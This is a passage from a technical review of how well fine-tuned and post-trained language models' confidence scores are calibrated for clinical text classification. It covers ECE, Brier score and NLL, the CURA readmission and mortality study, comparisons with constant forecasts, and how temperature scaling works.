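| ESIM | 4 million | 88.3 / 1.3 | 87.8 / 3.7 | 52.1 / 7.0 |
| BERT | 110 million | 90.0 / 2.5 | 90.3 / 2.7 | 79.4 / 2.5 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 91.2 / 1.9 | 91.1 / 2.3 | 82.5 / 1.8 |

On QQP and SWAG, the pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two small networks, but on SNLI one of the small networks, DA, had the lowest ECE. The larger of the two small networks was always more accurate and worse calibrated than the smaller one, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but this pattern did not extend to BERT and RoBERTa.

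*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) notes that these findings cast doubt on beliefs based on older networks. It also found that larger pretrained models were better calibrated on commonsense reasoning, which SWAG tests, but not on other tasks.

The good results carried over only partly to text from other sources. When Desai and Durrett tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on, the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa ranged from 3.6% to 12.6%. The small networks usually had a higher ECE, which reached 40% for DA on the harder version of SWAG.

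### Data, difficulty and training time

The amount of labelled data is an obvious difference between the two studies. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, while the full 20 Newsgroups set has around 9,000 training posts. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, measured the effect of data directly by fine-tuning RoBERTa for ten epochs on all of a training set and on a tenth of it. Desai and Durrett used a RoBERTa of the same size, so the results can go side by side:

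| Study | Task (number of classes) | Training examples | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Question types (6) | 490 | 6.0% | 4.1% | 0.68 |
| | | 4,900 | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.93 |
| | Film reviews (2) | 700 | 8.8% | 7.4% | 0.85 |
| | | 7,000 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| | Newsgroups (20) | 910 | 23.4% | 11.4% | 0.49 |
| | | 9,100 | 14.0% | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| Desai and Durrett | QQP (2) | 360,000 | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.26 |
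| | SNLI (3) | 550,000 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.22 |
| | SWAG (4) | 73,000 | 17.6% | 1.8% | 0.10 |

For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE therefore cannot exceed the error rate, and the last column would be 1 for a model that was completely certain of every answer.

QQP and the smaller set of film reviews are the most closely matched pair. Both tasks have two classes, and RoBERTa's error rate is about 9% on each. QQP has roughly 500 times as much training data, and RoBERTa's ECE is 2.3% on QQP, compared with 7.4% on the film reviews. The film reviews' smaller test set inflates their ECE, but probably by no more than one percentage point.

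Task difficulty matters because a model can be overconfident each time it makes an error. The newsgroup task has the highest ECE in the table, even though its ratio is not especially high, because the model makes so many mistakes. The number of classes seems to matter less in itself. RoBERTa had a lower ECE when sorting questions into six types than when sorting film reviews into two. For a given amount of data, though, more classes leave fewer examples of each.

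More data lowered ECE in all three of Kim and colleagues' tasks, but partly because the model made fewer errors. On two of the tasks, ECE rose relative to the error rate. With 4,900 training questions, the model was right 97.4% of the time and almost completely certain of every answer. Training for ten epochs on ten times the data also means ten times as many weight updates, so the logits could grow further.

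Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked this process in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained model, while varying one factor at a time, including the number of examples, training steps and adjustable parameters. At first, in what they call the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. Later, in the over-fitted state, accuracy levels off, but confidence keeps rising and ECE rises with it.

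This is the best available explanation of the disagreement. A model can appear well calibrated in a study that stops training early, or that uses a task on which accuracy is still improving, and then become overconfident with more training. Overconfidence can occur even with a large dataset. On MNLI, a task like SNLI with about 390,000 training pairs, Chen and colleagues' T5 was 86.5% accurate with an average confidence of 94.9%.

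They also found that confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training, even while ECE was falling. The T5 model's average confidence in its wrong answers on MNLI was 84%. This is the more worrying finding for a hospital, because a developer who watched only ECE could see an improvement while errors became harder to catch with a confidence cut-off.

### What fine-tuning does to the pretrained model

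Pretraining does not seem to cause the overconfidence. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning, on its original task of filling in masked words. Its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% across seven datasets, and rose only moderately with half the words masked instead of the usual 15%.

They then fine-tuned the model on QQP and recorded its average confidence during training on three kinds of text: other Quora questions, pairs of tweets, and Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task. Confidence rose on all three. It was highest on the Wikipedia passages, where no answer made sense, and reached nearly 100% after three epochs.

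He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. They found that fine-tuning pushed the internal representations of different classes further apart and made text from different sources harder to distinguish. If forgetting is the cause, keeping the model closer to its pretrained state should help. They tried several ways to do this, such as freezing most of the weights or continuing the masked-word task alongside fine-tuning. These methods gave better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, especially on text from other sources.

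That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the same methods also limit how closely the model can fit the training labels, so they may work partly by restraining the logits. Fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts based on single keywords. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) points out that a model with low calibration error may still rely on such shortcuts.

### Generative models before and after post-training

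Research since 2025 has found a similar change in generative language models, whose calibration tends to be good after pretraining but poor after post-training. Developers pretrain these models to predict the next token, then post-train them to follow instructions, using example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct answers.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports more than 650 evaluations of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each question the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. (Reasoning step by step had a different effect on pretrained models, making them underconfident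 on mathematics problems.)

The paper explains the first result by linking calibration to the loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its expected cross-entropy, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement if the model can recognise the questions. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that real pretraining gets that far, and their experiments support this assumption.

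Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, removes the incentive to state the right probability. Suppose answer A is correct 70% of the time for questions of some type, and B is correct otherwise. A model that gives A with probability $q$ earns an average reward of

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

if each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The reward is highest at $q = 1$, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at $q = 0.7$. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes worse calibration as a known effect of such rewards, which have become the dominant way to train reasoning models.

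A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* supports the same conclusion. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than the third, which had undergone both this fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Calibration errors can be large on medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o, a post-trained model, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. It also reports overconfidence in post-trained models from four open families on MMLU, a general knowledge test. These results matter to a developer deciding which version of a generative model to fine-tune, but the figures do not carry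 over to a classifier of discharge notes because they come from generative models answering exam questions.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

A hospital with few labelled notes might start from a post-trained model. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They tested them on five non-medical text classification tasks with 2 to 77 classes, using the probability the model gave to each class name as its class probability.

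Without fine-tuning, these probabilities were mostly worse than those of a baseline that ignored the text and always gave the class base rates. LLaMA had a higher cross-entropy than this baseline on four of the five tasks, and Qwen did on three.

Estienne and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on between 32 and 2,464 examples with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved greatly on most tasks, but the probabilities were still overconfident. Stopping training when the loss on held-out examples was lowest produced better probabilities but slightly more errors, so the trade-off that Guo and colleagues had seen in their image classifier also occurred with LoRA's small number of trainable weights.

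Two further results closely fit the cross-entropy mechanism. Calibration was already perfect on the fine-tuning examples, so a correction fitted on them changed nothing. On held-out examples, shrinking all the log-probabilities by the same factor worked best, and more flexible corrections did no better. This would be expected if fine-tuning had got the classes broadly right and then made the logits too large.

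The amount of data probably explains the apparent conflict with the Mistral comparison, where fine-tuning with cross-entropy did relatively little harm. A proper loss such as cross-entropy favours calibrated probabilities only while the training examples represent new ones well, and a few hundred examples stop doing so after a few passes.

### Small models can be overconfident too

Over-parameterisation makes it easy to fit every training label, but it cannot fully explain overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of $d$ input features into a probability, is overconfident even when the labels come from a true logistic model and there are many more cases $n$ than features. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount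 roughly proportional to $d/n$.

The cause is noise in the fitted weights. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows in simulations that the weights tend to be too large. The noise also makes the classifier rely somewhat too much on some features and too little on others. Suppose the classifier gives a patient a score of 2.2, which it converts to a probability of 0.9, but the true score of such patients is only 80% as large. Their actual probability is then about 0.85.

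The proof assumes normally distributed features and no penalty on large weights, and a suitable penalty generally reduces the error. Overconfidence isn't universal either, since Bai and colleagues constructed a different kind of classifier that is underconfident at some levels. According to theoretical work that Mattei and Loureiro cite, calibration also doesn't always get steadily worse as models grow.

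For a clinical classifier, the ratio $d/n$ still gives a rough sense of scale. The final layer of a BERT-sized encoder is close to a logistic regression on 768 numbers, so $d/n$ is below 0.01 with 100,000 labelled notes and 0.15 with 5,000. These ratios exclude the millions of weights in the layers below, which fine-tuning also adjusts.

When there are more features than cases, the classifier can usually separate the training labels perfectly. The weights then grow as long as training continues, and nearly all the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues point out that such probabilities must be overconfident unless the inputs almost determine the outcome. The topic of a newsgroup post is usually clear from its text, but whether a patient returns within 30 days depends partly on what happens after the physician signs the note. A readmission model that fits every training label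 has therefore fitted a lot of noise. The benchmarks in this section may understate how overconfident it will be, because most of them test for something already in the text.

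## How can high accuracy hide overconfidence?

A readmission model that has fitted noise can still score well on accuracy and F1, because both depend only on which label the model picks. A wrong "no return" counts as one error whether the model's confidence is 0.51 or 0.999. A physician might double-check the prediction at 0.51 but would have little reason to question the one at 0.999. NLL distinguishes the two errors, with a penalty of 0.71 for the first and 6.9 for the second.

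Real models can tie on F1 and differ widely in calibration. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, fine-tuned BERT to tag news stories with any of 103 topics and tried several ways of coping with topics that have few examples. The table gives macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the topics) and calibration error in percentage points, also averaged over the topics:

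| Training method | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 67.8 | 7.8 |
| Extra weight on topics that apply | 68.7 | 9.0 |
| Repeating stories on rare topics | 68.7 | 9.4 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. A developer who looked only at macro-F1 would see a three-way tie and could easily pick a model with 1.7 times the calibration error of the best-calibrated one. Henning and colleagues saw similar patterns on hospital notes.

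Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while a single model's confidence changes. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, used BioMistral, a generative model trained on biomedical papers, to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five types such as "methods" and "results". They computed each class's probability from either the sum or the average of the log-probabilities of the tokens in its name. With one of their prompts, accuracy was 69.5% with sums and 69.7% with averages, but ECE was 0.104 with sums and 0.296 with averages. A classifier with its own final layer gives one logit per class, so its developer doesn't have to choose between summing and averaging.

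### The ceiling on ECE

High accuracy also limits how large ECE can get. As the previous section noted, the ECE of a model that is overconfident in every bin cannot exceed its error rate. For such a model, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and the sum simplifies:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

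The last step holds because confidence cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a model is 97% accurate and gives every answer with a confidence of 1. Its ECE is only 0.03, which would pass for good calibration in most papers, but the model is as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy. Its confidence scores also can't help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong, because they are all the same. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also notes that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

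Another two-class model could also be 97% accurate on the same 1,000 notes. It might give 900 answers with confidence 0.95, 3 of them wrong, and 100 answers with confidence 0.60, 27 of them wrong.

| | Always certain | Two levels of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| ECE | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Brier score | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Errors found by reviewing the 100 least confident answers | about 3 | 27 |

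The model that is always certain has a lower expected calibration error (ECE). But a hospital could catch nine-tenths of the other model's errors by reviewing a tenth of its answers. Because the always-certain model gives every answer the same confidence, a reviewer could only pick its notes at random.

Some published ECEs look good but are not far below what an equally accurate model would get if it were certain of every answer. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) used reports of cancer scans from Oxford hospitals to train BERT classifiers to detect when a report's conclusion contradicts its findings. The researchers created the contradictions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right". Models with 6, 8 and 12 layers were between 94.6% and 95.9% accurate. Their ECE was between 0.027 and 0.033, and Warr and colleagues describe them as well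 calibrated. Classifiers with the same accuracy that were certain of every answer would have had an ECE of only 0.041 to 0.054.

The next table divides ECE by the error rate, as in the previous section, for the PET/CT classifiers and for PubMedBERT, an encoder that Rasmussen and Qin fine-tuned on about 176,000 sentences from medical abstracts for the same five-way task:

| Model | Error rate | ECE | ECE ÷ error rate |
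|---|---|---|---|
| PET/CT reports, 4 layers | 31.5% | 16.5% | 0.52 |
| PET/CT reports, 6 to 12 layers | 4.1% to 5.4% | 2.7% to 3.3% | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| PubMedBERT, abstract sentences | 17.3% | 7.2% | 0.42 |

The four-layer model has at least five times the ECE of the larger ones, but relative to its error rate it does about as well as they do or better. Much of the difference in ECE simply reflects how many mistakes each model makes. (Warr and colleagues binned by the probability of a contradiction instead of by confidence. The ceiling is the same for a model whose probabilities are too extreme on both sides of 0.5.)

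An underconfident model's ECE, by contrast, can exceed its error rate. The exam-note model that Abumelha and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.147 and an F1 of 0.986. An ECE above the error rate is therefore a sign that the model is underconfident in at least some bins. For example, in one run Rasmussen and Qin compressed BioMistral to four bits per weight and averaged the log-probabilities, which gave an ECE of 0.329 and an error rate of 0.295.

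### Confidence among the errors

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless, so evaluators should look separately at the answers it got wrong. *MLHNet-Lung*, a study of a classifier for lung CT images, reports a mean confidence of 0.963 for correct predictions and 0.475 for incorrect ones, with only six errors above 0.70. The classifier's ECE of 0.041 is higher than that of the better PET/CT classifiers, but sending every scan with confidence below 0.70 to a radiologist would catch all but those six errors. The T5 model from the previous section would be much harder to supervise this way because its average confidence in its wrong answers was 84%.

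AUROC can summarise this separation in one number, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) calls the task of telling correct answers from wrong ones by confidence "failure prediction" and treats it as separate from calibration. In the example of 1,000 notes, the model that is always certain scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the other model scores 0.91.

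Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors. If it gives 900 answers with a confidence of 0.99, about nine should be wrong. To test for overconfidence, an evaluator can add up $1 - \text{confidence}$ over all the answers above a cut-off to get the expected number of errors. The model is overconfident in that range if it made clearly more errors than this. In section two's first example, the expected number of errors in the top bin was 16, and the actual number was 56. A hospital that plans to accept answers above a cut-off without review should make this comparison at that cut-off, because nobody will catch the errors above it.

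### When nearly every patient has the same outcome

Accuracy is least informative when the outcome is rare. In the data that Wang and colleagues used for CURA, 0.88% of patients died within seven days of leaving hospital. A classifier that predicted survival for everyone would be 99.1% accurate without identifying a single death. If it also gave every prediction a confidence of 1, its ECE would be 0.0088. (F1 for death would be zero, so F1 does at least expose this classifier.)

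Accuracy can rank models in the wrong order when the outcome is somewhat more common. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) predicted deaths in hospital from notes written during the first 48 hours of intensive care. About 11% of the 2,448 test patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be about 89% accurate. Their fine-tuned encoder, ClinicalModernBERT, was only 84.1% accurate, while a simpler neural network trained on the same notes reached 90.0%. Yet the encoder had the higher AUROC (0.876 against 0.823) and, at a cut-off of 0.5, identified 68% of the deaths, compared with 37% for the simpler network.

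Test sets with an artificial mix of cases can hide the problem. About 74% of the reports in Warr and colleagues' test set contained an inserted contradiction, and on that mix their 12-layer model was 95.9% accurate. It flagged 97.3% of the contradictory reports and 7.9% of the others. If only 4% of reports had a contradiction, the model would be 92.3% accurate at the same rates, compared with 96% for software that never flagged anything.

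Medical coding involves thousands of rare outcomes at once. Henning and colleagues' hospital dataset has 8,930 codes. If a note has 15 of them, a model that assigns none would be right in 99.8% of its yes-or-no decisions about that note. Codes that rarely apply also lower an average calibration error, as section two explained. Henning and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned the encoder BiomedBERT on these notes. With equal-count bins, the rarer a code was, the better calibrated the model appeared, because most of a rare code's bins held only probabilities close to zero.

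Henning and colleagues designed their own measure to limit this effect. For each code, they separated the notes to which the model assigned the code from the rest, divided each group into bins, normally five, and weighted all the bins equally. Even so, many codes with 10 to 100 training examples had a calibration error close to zero, because they were easy to predict or the model never assigned them. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for common and rare codes, as Henning and colleagues do.

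### The CURA study

Wang and colleagues studied outcomes rare enough for all these problems to arise. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, to predict five outcomes: death within 7 days of discharge, death within 30 days of discharge, death in hospital, an intensive care stay of more than a day, and discharge within 12 hours of admission. The two tasks on deaths after discharge used about 323,000 hospital stays, and the other three used about 142,000. They removed notes dated during or after a patient's death in hospital, because those notes mostly described the death and would have revealed the outcome.

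They fine-tuned three models already trained on biomedical or clinical text: BioGPT (347 million parameters) and the smaller encoders BioClinicalBERT and ClinicalBERT (about 110 million each). They trained each one for five epochs with class-weighted cross-entropy, a loss that gives more weight to mistakes on the rare outcome and tends to inflate predicted risks. Then they froze each model, trained 32 small networks on its output, and averaged the networks' predictions to get one risk per patient.

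CURA changes the loss for this second stage by adding two terms. One of them links each patient's uncertainty to the model's error. Let $a$ be the probability the model gives to the true outcome, and let $u$ be its uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the predicted risk and scaled so that a risk of 0.5 gives 1 and complete certainty gives 0. Apart from a constant weight, the term is

$$-(1-a)\log u - a\log(1-u).$$

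The penalty is small when the model is confident and right ($a$ near 1, $u$ near 0) and large when it is confident and wrong (both near 0).

The other term uses similar patients. For each note, the researchers found the 100 or 200 training notes (depending on the task) that the frozen model represented most similarly, and calculated the share of those patients who had the event. The term pulls the predicted risk towards that share, most strongly where those patients' outcomes were mixed.

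Wang and colleagues compared CURA with three alternatives built on the same fine-tuned models. The baseline trained the 32 networks with class-weighted cross-entropy alone. Monte Carlo dropout averaged ten predictions, each with randomly chosen units switched off. A deep ensemble averaged the predictions of five separately trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues did not test temperature scaling. They chose dropout and ensembles following Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who had found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models* that ensembles reduced uncertainty across clinical prediction tasks.

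CURA had the lowest Brier score and NLL on every task with all three models. These are the BioGPT results for death within seven days:

| Method | AUROC | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.852 | 0.032 | 0.120 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.862 | 0.034 | 0.127 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.029 | 0.110 |
| CURA | 0.892 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The term for individual patients accounted for most of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the Brier score to 0.019 and NLL to 0.077, while the term for similar patients lowered them to 0.023 and 0.118. The gain in AUROC was unusually large on this task. It was between 0.005 and 0.020 on the other BioGPT tasks, and AUROC barely changed with the two encoders.

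### Comparison with a constant forecast

Low Brier scores are easy to get when the outcome is rare. If a fraction $p$ of patients have the event, a forecast that gives everyone the risk $p$ has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. For death within seven days, that is 0.0088 × 0.9912, or 0.0087, well below CURA's score of 0.015 (lower is better).

Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. The constant-forecast columns below are a calculation from the event rates they give, and the other figures are their BioGPT results:

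| Outcome | Event rate | Brier, baseline | Brier, CURA | Brier, constant | NLL, CURA | NLL, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.0087 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.124 | 0.087 |
| Intensive care over a day | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.288 | 0.117 |
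| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0073 | 0.056 | 0.044 |

The constant forecast scores better than CURA on all five tasks, by both measures. CURA does even worse with the two encoders, where its Brier scores for death within seven days are 0.056 and 0.064.

As section two showed, the Brier score is the average squared calibration gap plus a remainder that is at most $p(1-p)$ for any model. For death within seven days, CURA's Brier score is 0.015 and the remainder is at most 0.0087, so the average squared gap must be at least 0.0063. Its square root is about 0.08, so the predicted risks are typically off by eight percentage points or more, for an outcome that fewer than one patient in a hundred has. The same calculation gives at least 15 points for the baseline. CURA is an improvement, but a clinician still couldn't read its output as a risk.

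The model may still be useful, because it ranks patients well, with an AUROC of 0.892, while the constant forecast cannot rank them at all. The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between forecasts when outcomes are this rare. A forecast of exactly zero risk of death for every patient would score 0.0088, almost the same as the constant forecast, although its NLL would be infinite if even one patient died.

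Probabilities that score worse than a constant forecast can still be corrected. Bakumenko and colleagues' encoder had a Brier score of 0.105, where a constant forecast would have scored about 0.098. Its predicted risks were much too high. According to the line they fitted to check calibration, only about 19% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.5 died. They then applied isotonic regression, a correction fitted on validation patients that can change the probabilities without reversing their order. The Brier score on the test patients fell to 0.072, and AUROC hardly changed (0.876 before, 0.873 after). Wang and colleagues did not try such a correction on their baseline, so it is unclear from their study whether a corrected baseline would have matched CURA.

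### The false reassurance rate

Wang and colleagues also measured the failure they considered most dangerous, a confident prediction that a patient is safe when the patient then has the event. Their false reassurance rate is the share of patients with the event for whom both the predicted risk and the uncertainty $u$ were below 0.1. With BioGPT, CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks, with substantial reductions for death within 7 and 30 days. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better on the fifth, death in hospital. The pattern was similar with both thresholds at 0.05 or 0.15.

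The measure is stricter than its limit of 0.1 on predicted risk suggests, because a low-risk prediction has an uncertainty below 0.1 only if the predicted risk is below about 1.3%. The risk limit only excludes patients whom the model is nearly certain will have the event. As a result, a constant forecast that gives everyone a 0.88% risk of death within seven days has a false reassurance rate of 100%, while one that gives everyone a 2.87% risk of death within 30 days has a rate of zero.

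A model could also reduce the rate to zero by assigning every patient a risk of 50%. Such inflation probably doesn't explain CURA's results, because raising every risk would have made the Brier score worse. Still, a low rate is evidence of safety only if the model also clears a reasonable number of patients.

Death within seven days is rare enough that even a calibrated model would be nearly certain about most patients, since the event rate of 0.88% corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.07. Wang and colleagues describe the baseline, dropout and ensemble models as severely overconfident about this outcome because most of the models' predictions had an uncertainty near zero, but the Brier scores are better evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

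It is harder to score well in the CURA workload analysis by inflating risk estimates. The researchers sorted patients by uncertainty, let the model handle a fixed share of them, starting with those it was most certain about, and counted the missed events per 1,000 patients in that group. CURA missed fewer events than the alternatives over most of the range of shares. Hospitals that use the false reassurance rate can get a similar safeguard by also reporting the share of all patients whom the model placed below the same thresholds.

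## How does temperature scaling correct overconfidence?

CURA improves a model's probabilities by changing how it is trained. Temperature scaling leaves the trained model alone and divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers confidence, and all $K$ classes approach a probability of $1/K$ as $T$ grows. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and raises confidence, and the top class approaches a probability of 1 as $T$ falls towards zero. The class with the largest logit is the same at every temperature, so the predicted labels don't change.

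With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ reduces the gap to 2 and the confidence to 0.881.

| Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.852 |

Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increases the error rate implied by these confidences from 27% to 38% for a gap of 1, from 1.8% to 11.9% for a gap of 4, and from 0.09% to 2.9% for a gap of 7. The relative increase is largest for the most confident answers, which a hospital would be most likely to accept without review.

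A developer who has only the probabilities can still use temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one. At $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Rounded probabilities can make the result inaccurate, because a probability reported as 1.000 could come from a logit gap of 8 or of 20.

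### Fitting the temperature

Developers fit $T$ on the calibration set, in four steps:

1. Freeze the fine-tuned model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it once on the calibration notes and save the logits and the true labels.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on those notes.
4. Apply that $T$ to the test set, and compare ECE, NLL and the Brier score before and after.

In use, the software divides the logits of each new note by the same $T$.

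In a simple case the third step can be done by hand. Suppose every prediction on the calibration set has a logit gap of 4, so the model's confidence is always 0.982, but only 90% of its labels are right. If $g$ is the gap after scaling, the NLL is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{g}).$$

NLL is lowest when the confidence, $1/(1+e^{-g})$, equals 0.9, which means $g = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The temperature is therefore $4/2.20$, or about 1.82. NLL falls from 0.418 to 0.325, and the calibration error falls from 0.082 to zero.

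NLL is also the loss that made the model overconfident in training. It is much safer for fitting the temperature because the model has not been trained on the calibration notes and makes realistic errors on them, and because a single parameter is unlikely to overfit.

The search for $T$ also takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to run again. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Desai and Durrett tried values of $T$ in steps of 0.01. The Python library scikit-learn now offers temperature scaling in its calibration tool.

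Fitting a temperature takes so little compute that developers can also use it to decide when to stop training. Section three described a dilemma in which the most accurate saved version of a network was more overconfident than an earlier one. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation NLL after scaling. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, this gave a test NLL of 0.983, compared with 1.015 when they chose the version by its unscaled NLL. Both final models were temperature-scaled, and both were about 73% accurate. The experiments covered images and tabular data, where the advantage became clear only with about 10,000 cases or more, so it may not carry over to a few hundred labelled notes.

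### Why there is one best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature, $\beta = 1/T$. For a note with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and true label $y$, the loss is

$$\log\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_j}\Bigr) - \beta z_y.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is the average logit under the model's scaled probabilities minus the logit of the true label. The slope's rate of change is the variance of the logits under those probabilities, which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in $\beta$, meaning its curve never bends downwards, so any minimum a search finds is the global one. Mattei and Loureiro's result in section three shows that there is exactly one best $\beta$ if the model misclassifies at least one calibration case.

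The curve is not convex when plotted against $T$ itself, because it levels off towards $\log K$ as $T$ grows. It still has only one minimum, since each value of $T$ corresponds to one value of $\beta$.

At the minimum, the average slope is zero, so the average logit of the true labels equals the average expected under the scaled probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro express the same balance in terms of the loss. At the best temperature, the NLL on the calibration set equals the average NLL the model would have if its scaled probabilities were exactly right. Both are 0.325 in the hand-worked case.

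This balance does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy. With two classes and several groups of notes, it requires that the quantity

$$\text{logit gap} \times (\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})$$

average to zero over the notes, where the gap is the one before scaling. Notes with large gaps therefore count for more. Suppose half the calibration notes have a gap of 4 and 90% of their labels are right, while the other half have a gap of 1 and 70% are right:

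| | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 | 0.90 | 0.982 | 0.914 |
| Gap of 1 | 0.70 | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| All notes | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.779 |

A search can find this temperature using only the sign of the balance. At $T = 1$, the two groups contribute 4 × (0.90 − 0.982) and 1 × (0.70 − 0.731). The sum is negative, so the confidence is too high and $T$ must rise. At $T = 2$, the sum is positive, so the answer lies between 1 and 2. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to 1.69. Berta and colleagues use this method, called bisection, with 30 halvings.

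The notes with large gaps need a temperature of 1.82 and the others need 1.18, so the best single temperature leaves the model slightly overconfident on the first group and makes it underconfident on the second. It lowers ECE from 0.057 to 0.035.

Developers can also choose $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy, a method called expectation consistency. In this example, it gives a temperature of about 1.48 and an ECE of 0.037, so neither rule has much of an advantage. Mattei and Loureiro cite experiments in which expectation consistency was competitive with minimising NLL.

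The curvature of the loss also shows how precisely the data determine $T$. In the hand-worked case with 90% accuracy, 100 calibration notes would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.6 for $T$, which corresponds to a corrected confidence between 0.82 and 0.95. With 1,000 notes, the intervals would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.0 and 0.88 to 0.92. A single parameter is hard to overfit, but a small calibration set can still give an inaccurate estimate of it.

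### When the calibration set contains no errors

Temperature scaling fails if the model classifies every calibration note correctly. NLL then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, just as the training loss in section three kept falling as the logits grew. Confidence goes to 1 on all notes, including new ones that the model gets wrong.

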